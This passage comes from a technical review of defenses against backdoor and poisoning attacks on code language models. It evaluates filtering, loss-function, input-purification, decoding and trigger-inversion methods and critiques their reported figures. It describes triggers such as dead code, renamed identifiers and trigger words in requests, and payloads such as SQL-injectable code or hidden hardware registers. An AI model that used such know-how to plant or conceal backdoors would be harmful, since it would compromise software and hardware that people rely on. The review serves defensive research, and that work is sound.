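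Average scores for individual tokens support this explanation. With the 4-gram model, the trigger scored 0.0490, more than 12 times the next-highest score. With CodeBERT, it scored 0.0009, well below the ordinary word `Context` at 0.0038. The study calls these scores perplexities, but perplexity can't be less than 1, so they are probably the average changes in perplexity from deleting each token.

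The tokenizer, the program that splits code into tokens, matters just as much. KillBadCode uses CodeLlama's tokenizer even though its language model is a 4-gram model. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with CodeBERT's tokenizer on defect detection, average recall fell from 100% to 8.37% and average FPR rose from 10.07% to 14.53%, a worse result than deleting samples at random.

They say that CodeBERT's tokenizer cuts code into larger pieces, which could explain the failure on identifier triggers. If the tokenizer keeps a renamed variable in one piece, the trigger never appears as a separate token, and its effect is spread over many different names. But the larger pieces don't explain the 8.31% recall on identical dead code. Any tokenizer should turn the same statement into much the same tokens in every poisoned sample, so the drops for those tokens should still add up.

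The researchers also chose ten tokens and n = 4 by testing on data they had poisoned themselves. With fewer than ten tokens, KillBadCode missed some poisoned samples, and with more than ten, it deleted more clean samples without finding more poisoned ones. As with the tuned settings for spectral signatures, a real defender could not repeat these tests.

### Reducing the damage to clean data

*A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces DetBadCode, which extends KillBadCode with two checks that spare clean samples.

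Token-label analysis removes harmless tokens from the list of ten. When an attacker inserts a trigger into faulty functions and relabels them "not defective", the trigger occurs almost entirely under that label. A harmless token should be roughly as common under both labels. For each token t, DetBadCode calculates

NFR(t) = log( P(t | label 0) / P(t | label 1) )

where P(t | label 0) is how often t occurs in code labeled "not defective" and P(t | label 1) is how often it occurs in code labeled "defective". If the token is equally common under both labels, NFR is zero. If it is four times as common under "not defective", NFR is about 1.4, using natural logarithms. DetBadCode combines this ratio with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ overall. It keeps a token on the list only if the bias has a Z-score of at least 3, which means that it is at least three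 standard deviations from the average.

DetBadCode then uses static analysis to examine each sample that contains one of the remaining tokens. It deletes the sample only if removing the token wouldn't change the code's meaning or stop it from compiling. For example, a function named `get_credential` with a meaningless suffix would mean the same without the suffix. To test this, DetBadCode compares CodeBERT's representations of the name with and without the suffix.

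Yuan and colleagues tested DetBadCode on three triggers that had caused many false positives: BadCode with five tokens, varied dead code and renaming. Recall stayed at 100% in every case. They also tried each check separately on two tasks. The table gives the average false positive rate (FPR) over the three triggers, recalculated from the individual results because some printed averages do not match them.

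| Checks used | Defect detection | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|
| None (KillBadCode) | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Static analysis only | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Token-label analysis only | 9.4% | 7.1% |
| Both (DetBadCode) | 6.2% | 6.4% |

Token-label analysis accounts for most of the improvement. The study's table and conclusion both support this, although one passage attributes the larger reductions to static analysis.

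The checks work especially well together against varied dead code in defect detection. Static analysis alone lowered the FPR from 14.88% to 12.31%, and token-label analysis alone lowered it to 7.77%, but using both lowered it to 2.04%. This is probably because static analysis clears a sample only if none of its suspicious tokens is removable, so more clean samples pass once token-label analysis has shortened the list of suspicious tokens.

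The improvement was smaller on the other two tasks. The average FPR fell from 8.8% to 6.5% on code search and from 2.6% to 2.0% on code repair. The NFR formula compares two labels, which these tasks do not have, and Yuan and colleagues do not define a substitute.

Renaming remains the hardest case. Its FPR on defect detection was still 14.41%, so removing 219 poisoned functions means also deleting about 3,120 clean ones. For varied dead code, the new FPR means deleting about 440 clean functions.

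Yuan and colleagues also tested the CodePoisoner attack in which a language model writes a different trigger for each sample. The filter found 94.22% of the poisoned samples on defect detection, with an FPR of 23.52%. CodeDetector had found only 40.8% in its own test of this attack, though with different data and a higher poisoning rate. At 1% poisoning, a recall of 94.22% would leave about 13 poisoned functions in the dataset. The reported ASR of 97.66% appears to describe a model trained on the unfiltered data, so it doesn't show whether 13 samples are enough to plant a backdoor.

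The extension also adds figures for the rebuilt CodeDetector, which the KillBadCode paper had left out. Recall was 0% on three tasks and no more than 3.33% on code repair. But CodeDetector's reported FPR range on code search, 1.11% to 20.31%, is the same as KillBadCode's, and its recall range on code repair is the same as that of spectral signatures. These matches suggest a copying error, so the new figures do little to settle the dispute over CodeDetector.

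### The need for clean code

The trusted code that KillBadCode and DetBadCode need does not have to closely resemble the suspect data. In a clone detection test, Sun and colleagues trained the 4-gram model on Java code from a different dataset. Recall stayed at 100%, and the false positive rate rose only from 2.50% to 3.81%.

But the trusted code has to be clean. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of it with BadCode's fixed token, equivalent to ten snippets in a set of 2,000, recall on code repair fell from 100% to 0.11%. The method relies on the 4-gram model never having seen the trigger, and a few examples are apparently enough to make the trigger look normal.

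The filter therefore fails if the source of the trusted code is compromised. Yuan and colleagues suggest splitting that code into parts, training a separate model on each and comparing the lists of suspicious tokens the models produce. If one part's list is very different from the others, that part may contain poison. They do not report testing this, and it would not help if every part contained the same trigger.

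The methods also check only tokens in code, so they do not cover triggers in comments. Yuan and colleagues expect them to work less well against coding-style triggers, because these add no unusual token. Chen and colleagues tested KillBadCode and found that filtering also does not reliably protect against trigger-like weaknesses that arise in training on clean data.

### Looking for strange lines

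DEPA analyzes code line by line instead of token by token. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and the Hon Hai Research Institute in Taiwan, describe it in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*. The method looks for dead code, which usually takes up one or more whole lines, in datasets that pair task descriptions with code and are used to train code generation models.

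DEPA removes each line of a program in turn and uses CodeLlama to measure the perplexity of the description and the remaining code. Let Pⱼ be the perplexity without line j. The score of line i is the average over all the versions that still contain it:

Lᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ Pⱼ, over every line j except i

where n is the number of lines. DEPA flags a line if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for the program.

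In a four-line program with one line of dead code, the perplexity might be 6 with the dead line removed and 10 with any other single line removed. A line's score is the average perplexity of the three versions that keep it. The dead line scores 10, the average of 10, 10 and 10, and every other line scores about 8.7, the average of 10, 10 and 6. The dead line's score is 1.7 standard deviations above the program's average, so DEPA flags it.

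DEPA is in effect ONION applied to lines, with a threshold that adjusts to each program. Its formula looks different from ONION's but ranks lines in the same way, giving a line a high score exactly when the program is more predictable without it. Scoring whole lines solves the problem of the broken statement, at least when the trigger fits on one line. Unlike KillBadCode, DEPA needs no trusted code and does not depend on the same token recurring across many samples.

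Tsai and colleagues inserted fixed and varied dead code into 5% of the samples in collections of short Python exercises. They measured detection on two of these collections, MBPP and HumanEval, which have 974 and 164 exercises. DEPA's average F1 score was 0.28. ONION scored 0.14 with CodeLlama and 0.09 with CodeGPT, a smaller model. With CodeGPT, ONION did no better than a filter that flags every sample, which would also score about 0.09 at this poisoning rate.

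DEPA's own F1 score of 0.28 is also low. Even if DEPA had found all the poisoned samples, about five in six of the samples it flagged would have been clean. The threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the average is probably one reason. If the scores of ordinary lines followed a bell curve, about 7% of them would exceed it, and a clean ten-line program would have about an even chance of containing at least one such line. Raising the threshold to 1.9 increased the average F1 score to 0.45, which is a large difference, although Tsai and colleagues call the default setting's results comparable.

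DEPA located the trigger within a poisoned program with an average accuracy of 0.85, compared with at most 0.41 for any version of ONION. A person reviewing code flagged by DEPA would therefore usually know which line to check.

The study did not test KillBadCode. For defect detection with 5% of the data poisoned with dead code, KillBadCode's recall and false positive rate would give an F1 score of about 0.78 when the inserted statements are identical and 0.41 when they vary. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from C functions and a different kind of task, but they suggest that combining evidence across a dataset works better than judging each sample alone, even with a much weaker language model.

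Tsai and colleagues also ran Vulture and Pylint, two static analysis tools for Python, on the poisoned programs. Neither marked any of the inserted code as dead or unreachable. The inserted statements sat behind conditions that are never true or in loops that never run, while these tools mostly look for unused names and other problems visible in the code's structure. This weakens Sun and colleagues' argument that static analysis can easily catch dead-code triggers, which they gave as a reason for leaving such triggers out of their tests on released models.

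## Blocking a backdoor during training or at the time of use

A filter may leave enough poisoned samples to plant a backdoor, so a defender can instead train on the suspect data in a way that keeps the model from learning the trigger. Someone with a finished model can leave it unchanged and neutralize triggers in each input.

### A loss function that discounts improbable labels

DeCE, short for "deceptive cross-entropy", changes only the loss function used in training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*. The lead group is at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which is separate from Nanjing University. The method requires neither trusted code nor a guess about the trigger.

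The researchers first studied when models learn a backdoor. They trained several models on poisoned data and measured them after each epoch, or full pass through the data. The models learned the common patterns first and the trigger later. In one test, the attack success rate (ASR) jumped to nearly 90% by the third of 20 epochs.

Yang and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard loss function. If the model gives probability p to the token that appears in the training data, the loss for that token is −log p. Its gradient, which determines how strongly training adjusts the model, is

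−1/p

with respect to p. The gradient has a size of 2 when p is 0.5 and 1,000 when p is 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model that has mostly learned from clean code gives the attacker's output a very low probability, so the poisoned samples produce very large gradients.

DeCE limits them by mixing some of the correct answer into the model's prediction. Let y be 1 for the token in the training data and 0 for each of the other tokens in a vocabulary of size V. The first step, label smoothing, moves a little of the weight to the other tokens:

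y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/V

The second step blends the smoothed label with the predicted probability:

p′ = αᵉp + (1 − αᵉ)y′

Here e is the number of the epoch and α is slightly less than 1. The loss for one token of output is then

L = −Σ y′ log p′

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The blended distribution is "deceptive" because it makes the prediction look closer to the label than it is. Even if p is zero, p′ is not, and the gradient can't exceed αᵉ/(1 − αᵉ) in size. With α = 0.99, the limit is 99 in epoch 1 and about 4.5 in epoch 20, so it tightens as training goes on.

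Label smoothing is necessary because blending alone can make the gradients too small. When the researchers set the smoothing factor ε to zero, the model learned nothing and its BLEU score was zero.

Calling the gradients unlimited is a little misleading. A network computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p). Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the token's score therefore has size 1 − p, which is never more than 1. At p = 0.001, it is 0.999 under cross-entropy, but under DeCE it is only about 0.09 in epoch 1 and 0.004 in epoch 20. At p = 0.5, it is about 0.5 under both losses in epoch 1.

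DeCE nearly removes the influence of training examples to which the model assigns a very low probability. This affects both poisoned code and unusual but correct code, so a test of DeCE has to measure the quality of the model's normal output as well as the ASR.

### How DeCE compares with an older loss

Yang and colleagues tested five models with 125 to 350 million parameters on three datasets. Lyra and Pisces each have 1,600 training examples, which pair a description with Python or Java code containing a database query. The attacker poisoned 5% of these examples to make the model write code open to SQL injection, in which an outsider tampers with the query. In the third dataset, Bugs2Fix, the attacker poisoned 1% of the examples to make the model add an infinite loop.

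The evaluation used three triggers per dataset, for a total of 45 cases. The triggers for Lyra and Pisces were meaningless words or a fixed sentence structure in the description. Those for Bugs2Fix were a function name, dead code and AFRAIDOOR.

With CodeBERT and the function-name trigger on Bugs2Fix, DeCE lowered the ASR from 90.97% to 0%, while BLEU fell from 72.29 to 72.24. The ASR was also 0% in 42 of the other 44 cases and 0.05% in the remaining two. Figures this low are plausible because a model without a backdoor would almost never write the attacker's code by accident.

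The researchers also tested generalized cross-entropy (GCE), an older loss designed to limit the harm from wrong labels. These are averages over the nine cases for each model, calculated from the published results:

| Model | ASR: ordinary loss | ASR: GCE | ASR: DeCE | BLEU: ordinary loss | BLEU: GCE | BLEU: DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 65.5% | 1.4% | 0% | 60.9 | 60.3 | 60.9 |
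| GraphCodeBERT | 57.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 59.9 | 58.1 | 61.2 |
| CodeGen | 93.3% | 9.8% | 0% | 69.2 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| CodeT5 | 97.0% | 10.1% | 0.01% | 69.5 | 65.3 | 68.9 |
| CodeT5+ | 96.6% | 10.7% | 0.01% | 68.8 | 70.1 | 70.1 |

GCE came close to DeCE in most cases. With CodeBERT, GCE's average ASR was 0.20% when the triggers were a single meaningless word and a function name. Across all 45 cases, GCE lowered the average ASR from 82% to 6.5%, and the ASR was exactly 0% in 31. Much of DeCE's benefit may therefore come from discounting improbable labels, rather than from its particular formula for doing so.

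DeCE was more reliable, though. GCE barely worked against dead-code triggers on Bugs2Fix, where the ASR stayed at 91% with CodeT5 and 96% with CodeT5+. These two cases account for nearly two thirds of GCE's average remaining ASR. GCE also sometimes damaged the model. In one case, CodeT5's BLEU score on Lyra fell from 74.72 to 56.95, compared with 71.66 under DeCE.

Two other baseline defenses did harm in some tests. Moderate-fitting restrains training, for example with a lower learning rate, so that the model has less chance to learn the trigger. It cut CodeBERT's BLEU score on Lyra from about 56 to 34, and dead-code triggers still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 93% against CodeT5 on Bugs2Fix. BKI is meant to find and delete poisoned samples, but in one test on Lyra it raised the ASR from 57% to 94%, probably because it deleted clean samples and so increased the share of poisoned ones.

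DeCE lowered CodeT5's CodeBLEU score on Lyra from 80.0 to 73.6 with one trigger but hardly changed it with another. CodeBLEU is a version of BLEU that also considers the structure of the code. Neither measure shows whether the lost quality was concentrated in rare kinds of code, as the design of DeCE's loss function might suggest.

The method also lowered the ASR on Lyra from at least 90% to 0% for three models with six to seven billion parameters. On a larger collection of 15,800 coding examples, it left an ASR of 0% to 2.8%. The poisoning rate in that test is unclear, because the paper gives it as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places.

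Results on two classification tasks are harder to interpret. In code smell detection, where a model detects signs of poor design, CodeBERT had an accuracy of about 85% under DeCE but an ASR of exactly 0%. That would be surprising unless the ASR counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly without the trigger, which the paper doesn't specify.

Raising α improved BLEU but also raised the ASR. Yang and colleagues recommend values from 0.985 to 0.995. They based this range, like the filters' settings, on tests with planted poison.

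### Masking and replacing suspicious code

Researchers at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed CodePurify with co-authors at Beihang University and York University in Canada. The method works on the inputs to a trained model. The defender only needs to query the model and see the confidence scores for its answers.

The method relies on triggers concentrating the model's sensitivity in one place, whereas in clean code it is spread across many statements. *CodePurify* gives an example in which a backdoored detector labels a faulty C function as sound because of an inserted dead-code statement. Masking that statement changed the detector's confidence by 0.68 and corrected the label, while masking any other statement made little difference. Without the trigger, masking almost any statement in the function had a noticeable effect.

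To look for this pattern, CodePurify uses a parser to find every identifier and statement. It makes one masked copy of the code for each identifier, hiding all its occurrences, and one for each statement, hiding everything in the statement except keywords such as `return`. A multi-line `if` or `for` block counts as one statement, so CodePurify can mask a long piece of dead code at once.

Let c be the model's confidence in its answer to the original code and cᵢ its confidence in the same answer after element i is masked. The suspicion score of the element is

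Iᵢ = |c − cᵢ|

For code repair, where the answer is a sequence of tokens, c is the average confidence over the sequence. CodePurify converts the scores into a probability distribution and calculates its entropy, which is high when the probabilities are even and low when one dominates:

Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σ exp(Iⱼ)

H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

If H is below a threshold t, CodePurify treats the code as poisoned. It masks the element with the highest score and uses CodeBERT to fill the gap, then runs the suspect model again on the repaired code. If H is above the threshold, CodePurify keeps the model's original output. Replacing the element is safer than deleting it, because code with a missing variable name may no longer make sense.

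### A problem with the printed formula

The developers recommend t = 0.1 when there is no clean code for tuning the threshold. The formula can't produce values that low. Suppose a program has ten elements, and masking one of them changes the confidence by 1 while masking the others changes nothing. This is the clearest possible sign of a trigger. The suspicious element gets a probability of e/(e + 9), or 0.232, and each of the others gets 0.085. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

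H = −0.232 log 0.232 − 9 × 0.085 log 0.085 ≈ 2.23

If all ten scores were equal, the entropy H would be 2.30. The perfect trigger lowers it by only 3%, to a value more than 20 times the threshold. The drop is small because the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the exponential function can make one element at most 2.7 times as probable as another. Even a program with two elements has an entropy of at least 0.58. With the printed formula and a threshold of 0.1, CodePurify would therefore classify every program with more than one element as clean.

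Tuning the threshold would not solve the problem, because the entropy depends more on the number of elements than on the scores. The entropy is always between about 2.18 and 2.30 for a program with 10 elements and at least 2.36 for one with 12, so any threshold would mainly separate short programs from long ones.

The paper describes no further rescaling of the scores. Its threshold experiment is also inconsistent with the stated rule, under which a higher t should mark more clean programs as poisoned and so tend to lower accuracy on clean code. The paper reports that this accuracy instead rose sharply as t went from 0 to 0.1. The experiments probably used a different calculation from the published formula. Their results may still be sound, but someone who built CodePurify from the formula would not reproduce them.

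### CodePurify's results

The developers tested four attacks at two poisoning rates, 1% and 5%, on two models and three tasks. This makes 48 scenarios. The attacks were BNC's fixed and varied dead code and CodePoisoner's dead code and renaming. Each row of the table averages eight scenarios:

| Task and model | ASR: no defense | ASR: CodePurify | ASR: best other defense | Clean score: no defense | Clean score: CodePurify |
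|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% | 44.2% | 63.8% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% | 4.3% | 64.2% | 60.5% | 59.6% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 18.0% | 57.3% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 16.9% | 57.3% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| Code repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Code repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% | 2.6% | 14.7% | 83.6 | 83.5 |

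The clean score is accuracy for the two detection tasks and BLEU for repair. The other defenses were spectral signatures, activation clustering, ONION and an earlier method called OSeqL.

The 44% for CodeBERT on defect detection may not be the worst result, because even a clean CodeBERT had an ASR of about 31% on this dataset in Sun and colleagues' tests. On clone detection, their clean model had an ASR below 2%, so most of the remaining 17% to 18% probably comes from the backdoor. An attacker who could submit several variations of the same copied code might need only a few attempts to succeed.

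CodeT5's 4.3% ASR on defect detection, by contrast, seems too low, because a detector that is right only 60% of the time would normally pass more faulty functions than that. One possible explanation is that CodePurify replaces whichever element most affects the model's answer. With only two possible labels, replacing that element may often change "not defective" to "defective", even when the element isn't the trigger. The low ASR would then partly reflect a tendency to reverse the answer rather than accurate trigger detection.

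The check for poisoned code does the most to protect the model's normal performance. When the developers removed it and replaced the most suspicious element in every input, the ASR fell slightly further, but the average BLEU score for code repair fell by 25% with CodeBERT and 32% with CodeT5. The method also needed both kinds of masking. It did much worse against dead code without statement masks and was nearly useless against renaming without identifier masks.

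Querying the model with so many masked copies takes time. The average time per input rose from 0.01 to 0.21 seconds for defect detection, from 0.02 to 0.23 for clone detection and from 0.34 to 0.82 for code repair. ONION took about two seconds on each task. The delay would hardly matter to a developer checking one function, but the 21-fold increase for defect detection would matter to a company scanning millions.

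### Removing one line at a time

OSeqL uses the same sensitivity to find triggers. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), led by a group at the University of Houston, describe it in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*. OSeqL removes each line of the input in turn, records the model's prediction and confidence, and uses standard statistical tests to find a line whose removal has an unusually large effect. It reports the line only if removing it also changes the predicted label. A person then checks whether the line is dead code and makes the final decision.

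The researchers tested five models on defect and clone detection, using single-line dead-code triggers. OSeqL found almost every triggered input and usually identified the right line. But it also flagged 55% of clean inputs in defect detection and 75% in clone detection, averaged over the models and statistical tests.

In the C code used for defect detection, 39% of the false alarms were lines containing only a curly brace. Removing a brace breaks the code's structure, which can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. When Hussain and colleagues ignored these lines, the average F1 score rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Half of the test inputs carried a trigger, and all of those had fooled the model, so F1 would be much lower in ordinary use.

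In CodePurify's evaluation, OSeqL left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 57% to 75% on the two tasks. It did especially badly against renaming, where the ASR was at least 88% in every scenario, because deleting one line doesn't remove a name that appears on several. CodePurify avoids this weakness by masking every occurrence of a name together. However, Chen and colleagues found that neither CodePurify nor DeCE gave consistent protection against trigger-like weaknesses in unpoisoned models.

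### Separating essential requirements from other wording

Code generation models take requests in plain language, and a backdoor trigger can be an ordinary adjective in the request. One defense is to have another language model rewrite the request, but this may lose important details. In the DeCE experiments, rewriting with GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered CodeT5's BLEU score on Lyra from over 70 to about 44, and the attack still succeeded 7% to 10% of the time.

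*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defends models that write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Guang Yang, the first author of the DeCE paper, worked on it with colleagues at Zhejiang University and Nantong University. In their tests, the attacker tried to make the model add a hidden register that copies the circuit's input. The register doesn't change what the circuit does, so functional tests don't reveal it, and nobody can patch it out of a finished chip.

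The method assumes that attackers hide triggers in wording that doesn't affect the circuit's function. In a request for a "security" 8-bit synchronous counter with clean code, only "8-bit synchronous counter" determines what the circuit must do. A trigger that changed the required function could make the circuit fail its tests and expose the attack. The assumption holds for the attacks in the study, but other attacks could still place triggers in the functional requirements.

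A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters first extracts the functional requirements. To train it, two Verilog engineers labeled 100 examples by hand, GPT-4o labeled thousands more using these as a guide, and GPT-5 screened the results.

The code generation model then processes both the full request and the extracted requirements. Before each new token, it produces two sets of scores, one for each version. Let fᵢ be the score of token i given the full request and kᵢ its score given only the requirements. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the difference between the two sets is

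D = √( (1/V) × Σ (fᵢ − kᵢ)² )

and the combined score is

sᵢ = kᵢ + exp(−βD) × (fᵢ − kᵢ)

β is 1.5 by default. If the two versions give similar scores (D = 0.1), the full request keeps 86% of its extra influence. If the scores differ greatly (D = 2), it keeps only 5%, and the output depends almost entirely on the functional requirements. The model can therefore still follow harmless requests about style if they don't change its predictions too much.

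Yang and colleagues also derive an upper bound of 1/(βe), or about 0.25 at the default β, on how far any trigger can shift the scores. But the proof assumes that D is about as large as the trigger's own effect. D is an average over the whole vocabulary, so the two can be very different. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound.

### Tests on Verilog

The researchers fine-tuned three models on about 12,000 pairs of requests and Verilog code, of which 5% were poisoned. They used three triggers: a meaningless word inserted three times, an added sentence, and the adjective "security". They tested the models on VerilogEval-v2, with 156 tasks, and ResBench, with 56. These are the average ASRs over the three triggers, with β = 1.5:

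| Model | VerilogEval-v2: no defense | VerilogEval-v2: defended | ResBench: no defense | ResBench: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 88.9% | 3.1% | 91.7% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 86.5% | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.1% | 3.4% | 94.1% | 3.0% |

On VerilogEval-v2, the overall average ASR fell from 89% to 2.2%. The best alternative on this benchmark, rewriting the request with GPT-5, reduced it to 24%. Rewriting was least effective against the trigger "security", with an average ASR of 49%. GPT-5 sometimes replaced the word with "secure" or "safe", which could also activate the backdoor.

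The paper's headline figure for ResBench is 1.39%, but the average at the default setting is about 2.6%. The lower figure uses CodeLlama results that match those for β = 2.5. The difference is small, but the main comparison should have used one setting throughout.

The β needed for protection varies by model. DeepSeek-Coder was fully protected at β = 0.5, but CodeLlama still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88% on VerilogEval-v2 at that setting, and 44% at β = 1. Since a real defender can't measure the ASR, the safest choice for an untested model would be a high β. At β = 2.5, no model had an average ASR above 1.2% on either benchmark.

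Yang and colleagues report that the defense also improves the generated code. On VerilogEval-v2, the defended CodeLlama solved 44.2% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 35.3% for a model trained on clean data. This gain is doubtful because the percentages for the defended CodeLlama cannot come from the benchmark's 156 tasks. They fit 132 tasks for the meaningless-word trigger and 84 for each of the other triggers. If the missing tasks were harder than average, leaving them out could account for the whole improvement. The figures for the other two models fit 156 tasks, and their gains were only 0.2 and 3.0 points.

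All these quality figures for the defended models come from requests that contained a trigger, so they don't directly measure how the defense affects ordinary requests, which would make up nearly all of a model's real use.

The defense depends heavily on the extractor. Engineers checked 100 of its outputs and rated 80 as complete, 17 as partly correct and 3 as failures. Some failures came from wording such as "efficient implementation", which could be a matter of style or a real constraint on the design. To test the effect of removing too much, the researchers replaced the extracted requirements with just the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs. At β = 1.5, Qwen2.5-Coder's ASR fell to 0%, but the model solved only 17% of the tasks, compared with 46% without the defense.

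The defense remained effective at different poisoning rates. With Qwen2.5-Coder on VerilogEval-v2, the undefended ASR rose from 46% at 1% poisoning to 97% at 10%, while the defended ASR rose from 1.5% to 4.7%. Extraction takes up to 0.2 seconds per request. The model must also process two versions of the request at every step, but generating 512 tokens with optimized software took about 1.5 seconds on a single graphics card.

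Yang and colleagues describe a defender who can reach the model only through an online service. But the method needs the score of every token in the vocabulary and control over how the model selects the next one. Someone who runs a downloaded model has both, while many commercial services offer neither.

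## Reconstructing the trigger from a suspect model

CodePurify and Semantic Consensus Decoding leave the backdoor in the model. To remove it, a defender needs some idea of what activates it, but someone who downloads a finished model has never seen the poisoned data. Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger from the model itself by searching for an input pattern that has the same effect.

### The search as an optimization problem

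In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues used this approach on image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. They reasoned that a small sticker on each photograph is enough to make a backdoored face recognition model mistake everyone for the same person, while a clean model would require large changes. For each label, the defender therefore finds the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images of everything else. The defender suspects that a label is the attacker's target if it needs a much smaller change than the rest.

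For code, the change is a short sequence of tokens, and the defender compares how well it works instead of how large it is. Let f be the model, y the label under suspicion, t a candidate trigger, and s₁ to s_N clean samples that belong to other labels. Writing s ⊕ t for a sample with the candidate inserted, the inversion loss is

L(t, y) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(sᵢ ⊕ t), y)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, or −log of the probability that the model gives to y. Suppose the defender inserts a candidate into 30 faulty functions. If a defect detector then gives each of them a 99% probability of being sound, the loss is 0.01. If it gives them 50%, the loss is 0.69.

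For each label, the defender looks for the candidate trigger t with the lowest loss. If one label's lowest loss is far below the others, that label is probably the attacker's target, and its t is an estimate of the trigger. The search uses the model's gradients, so it works on a downloaded model but not directly on one available only through an online service.

### Why tokens are harder to search than pixels

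An optimizer can find an image trigger by adjusting pixel brightness in many small steps that lower the loss. Tokens, however, have no values in between. A language model uses a table to convert each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding. An optimizer that adjusts these numbers directly usually ends up at a point that matches no token. The loss there can be very low even in a clean model, because the model was trained only on real tokens.

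Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, addressed this problem for text models. Their method, DBS, starts with blends of tokens and gradually forces the search to choose real ones. Each position in the trigger holds a weighted average of the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary. BERT, a standard text model, has 30,522 of them. The weight of token j is

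αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σ exp(wᵢ/λ)

where wⱼ is a score that the optimizer can adjust smoothly and λ is called the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on the token with the highest score. With three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the top token gets 51% of the weight at λ = 2, 67% at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 0.25.

A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a wrong token. At a high temperature, it moves easily between tokens but settles on a blend of them. DBS starts high and halves the temperature whenever the loss is below a set bound. If the loss is above the bound, DBS raises the temperature again, adds random noise to the scores and resumes the search. The real trigger has a low loss at every temperature, so a high loss shows that a token is wrong, a test that most optimization problems lack.

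On about 1,550 text models from TrojAI, a US government competition in detecting backdoors, DBS distinguished clean from backdoored models with an accuracy of 90.5% to 97.5%, depending on the dataset. In a smaller test, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each of three tasks, Shen and colleagues found that both parts of the temperature schedule mattered. When they never lowered the temperature, the method wrongly flagged 13 to 15 of the 20 clean models. When they lowered it but never raised it again, the method missed more backdoored models.

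### EliBadCode's search

Sun and colleagues tried DBS on code models and got poor results. Their own method, EliBadCode, searches only among real tokens.

It first shrinks the vocabulary. CodeBERT has 50,265 tokens, but many of them, such as brackets and operators, cannot be part of an identifier. EliBadCode keeps only the tokens that the programming language allows in names. For Java, this leaves 15,838. The filter applies the rules that a compiler enforces and ignores style conventions such as capitalization, so an attacker cannot get around it by choosing an odd-looking name. For a trigger of five tokens, the number of possible sequences falls from

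50,265⁵ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

to

15,838⁵ ≈ 1.0 × 10²¹

which is about 320 times fewer. The filter also restricts the method to identifier triggers. A dead-code statement usually contains operators or brackets, so EliBadCode could at best recover the names inside it.

EliBadCode next decides where to insert the candidates. Unlike CodePurify, it starts from clean samples and looks for the identifier that least affects the model's answer. This is meant to avoid adversarial perturbations, which are strings that fool the model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

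Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference between a real trigger and an adversarial string with one faulty function and a backdoored detector. The real trigger, `testo_init`, made the detector label the function as sound whichever identifier position it was placed in. The adversarial string worked only in some positions, including the first, third and eighth. Masking the identifier in the first or eighth position also caused some of the largest changes in the model's loss.

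EliBadCode measures this sensitivity separately for each sample. It replaces one identifier at a time with a placeholder for an unknown token and calculates

dᵢ = |loss on the original code − loss with identifier i masked|

where both losses refer to the correct label. It then inserts the candidate trigger at the identifier with the smallest dᵢ. A string that fools the model from there is more likely to be using the backdoor.

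EliBadCode searches for the trigger with an adapted version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to find text that makes language models comply with harmful requests. The search starts with five random tokens, a length that covers more than 90% of the identifiers in the data. In each round, EliBadCode uses the gradient to estimate how much every possible substitution would lower the loss, and shortlists the 64 most promising tokens for each of the five positions. It then makes 64 variants of the current trigger, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist for that position. It inserts every variant into the clean samples, measures the actual loss and keeps the variant with the lowest loss.

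In a hundred rounds, the search tests about 6,400 candidates for each label, out of 10²¹ possible sequences. Measuring each candidate's actual loss matters because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. UAT, an older method, also uses the gradient to choose replacement tokens. When Shen and colleagues set UAT to consider only the top-ranked token, it was less accurate than DBS on every TrojAI dataset, which they attribute to misleading gradients. EliBadCode's search belongs to the same family as UAT, but it checks many candidates before choosing one.

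Sun and colleagues found that 50 rounds were too few for some CodeT5 models, while 100 were enough in all 27 combinations of attack, task and model. With fewer than 20 clean samples, EliBadCode could not recover the trigger, probably because many unrelated strings can make a model give the wrong output on a handful of examples. Thirty samples gave the best results, but the team's server could not handle more, so the best number may be higher.

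### Finding the target label

EliBadCode repeats the search for each label and looks for one with an unusually low loss. Sun and colleagues say that they used the outlier rule from *Neural Cleanse*. This rule compares each value x with the median of all the values:

index = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

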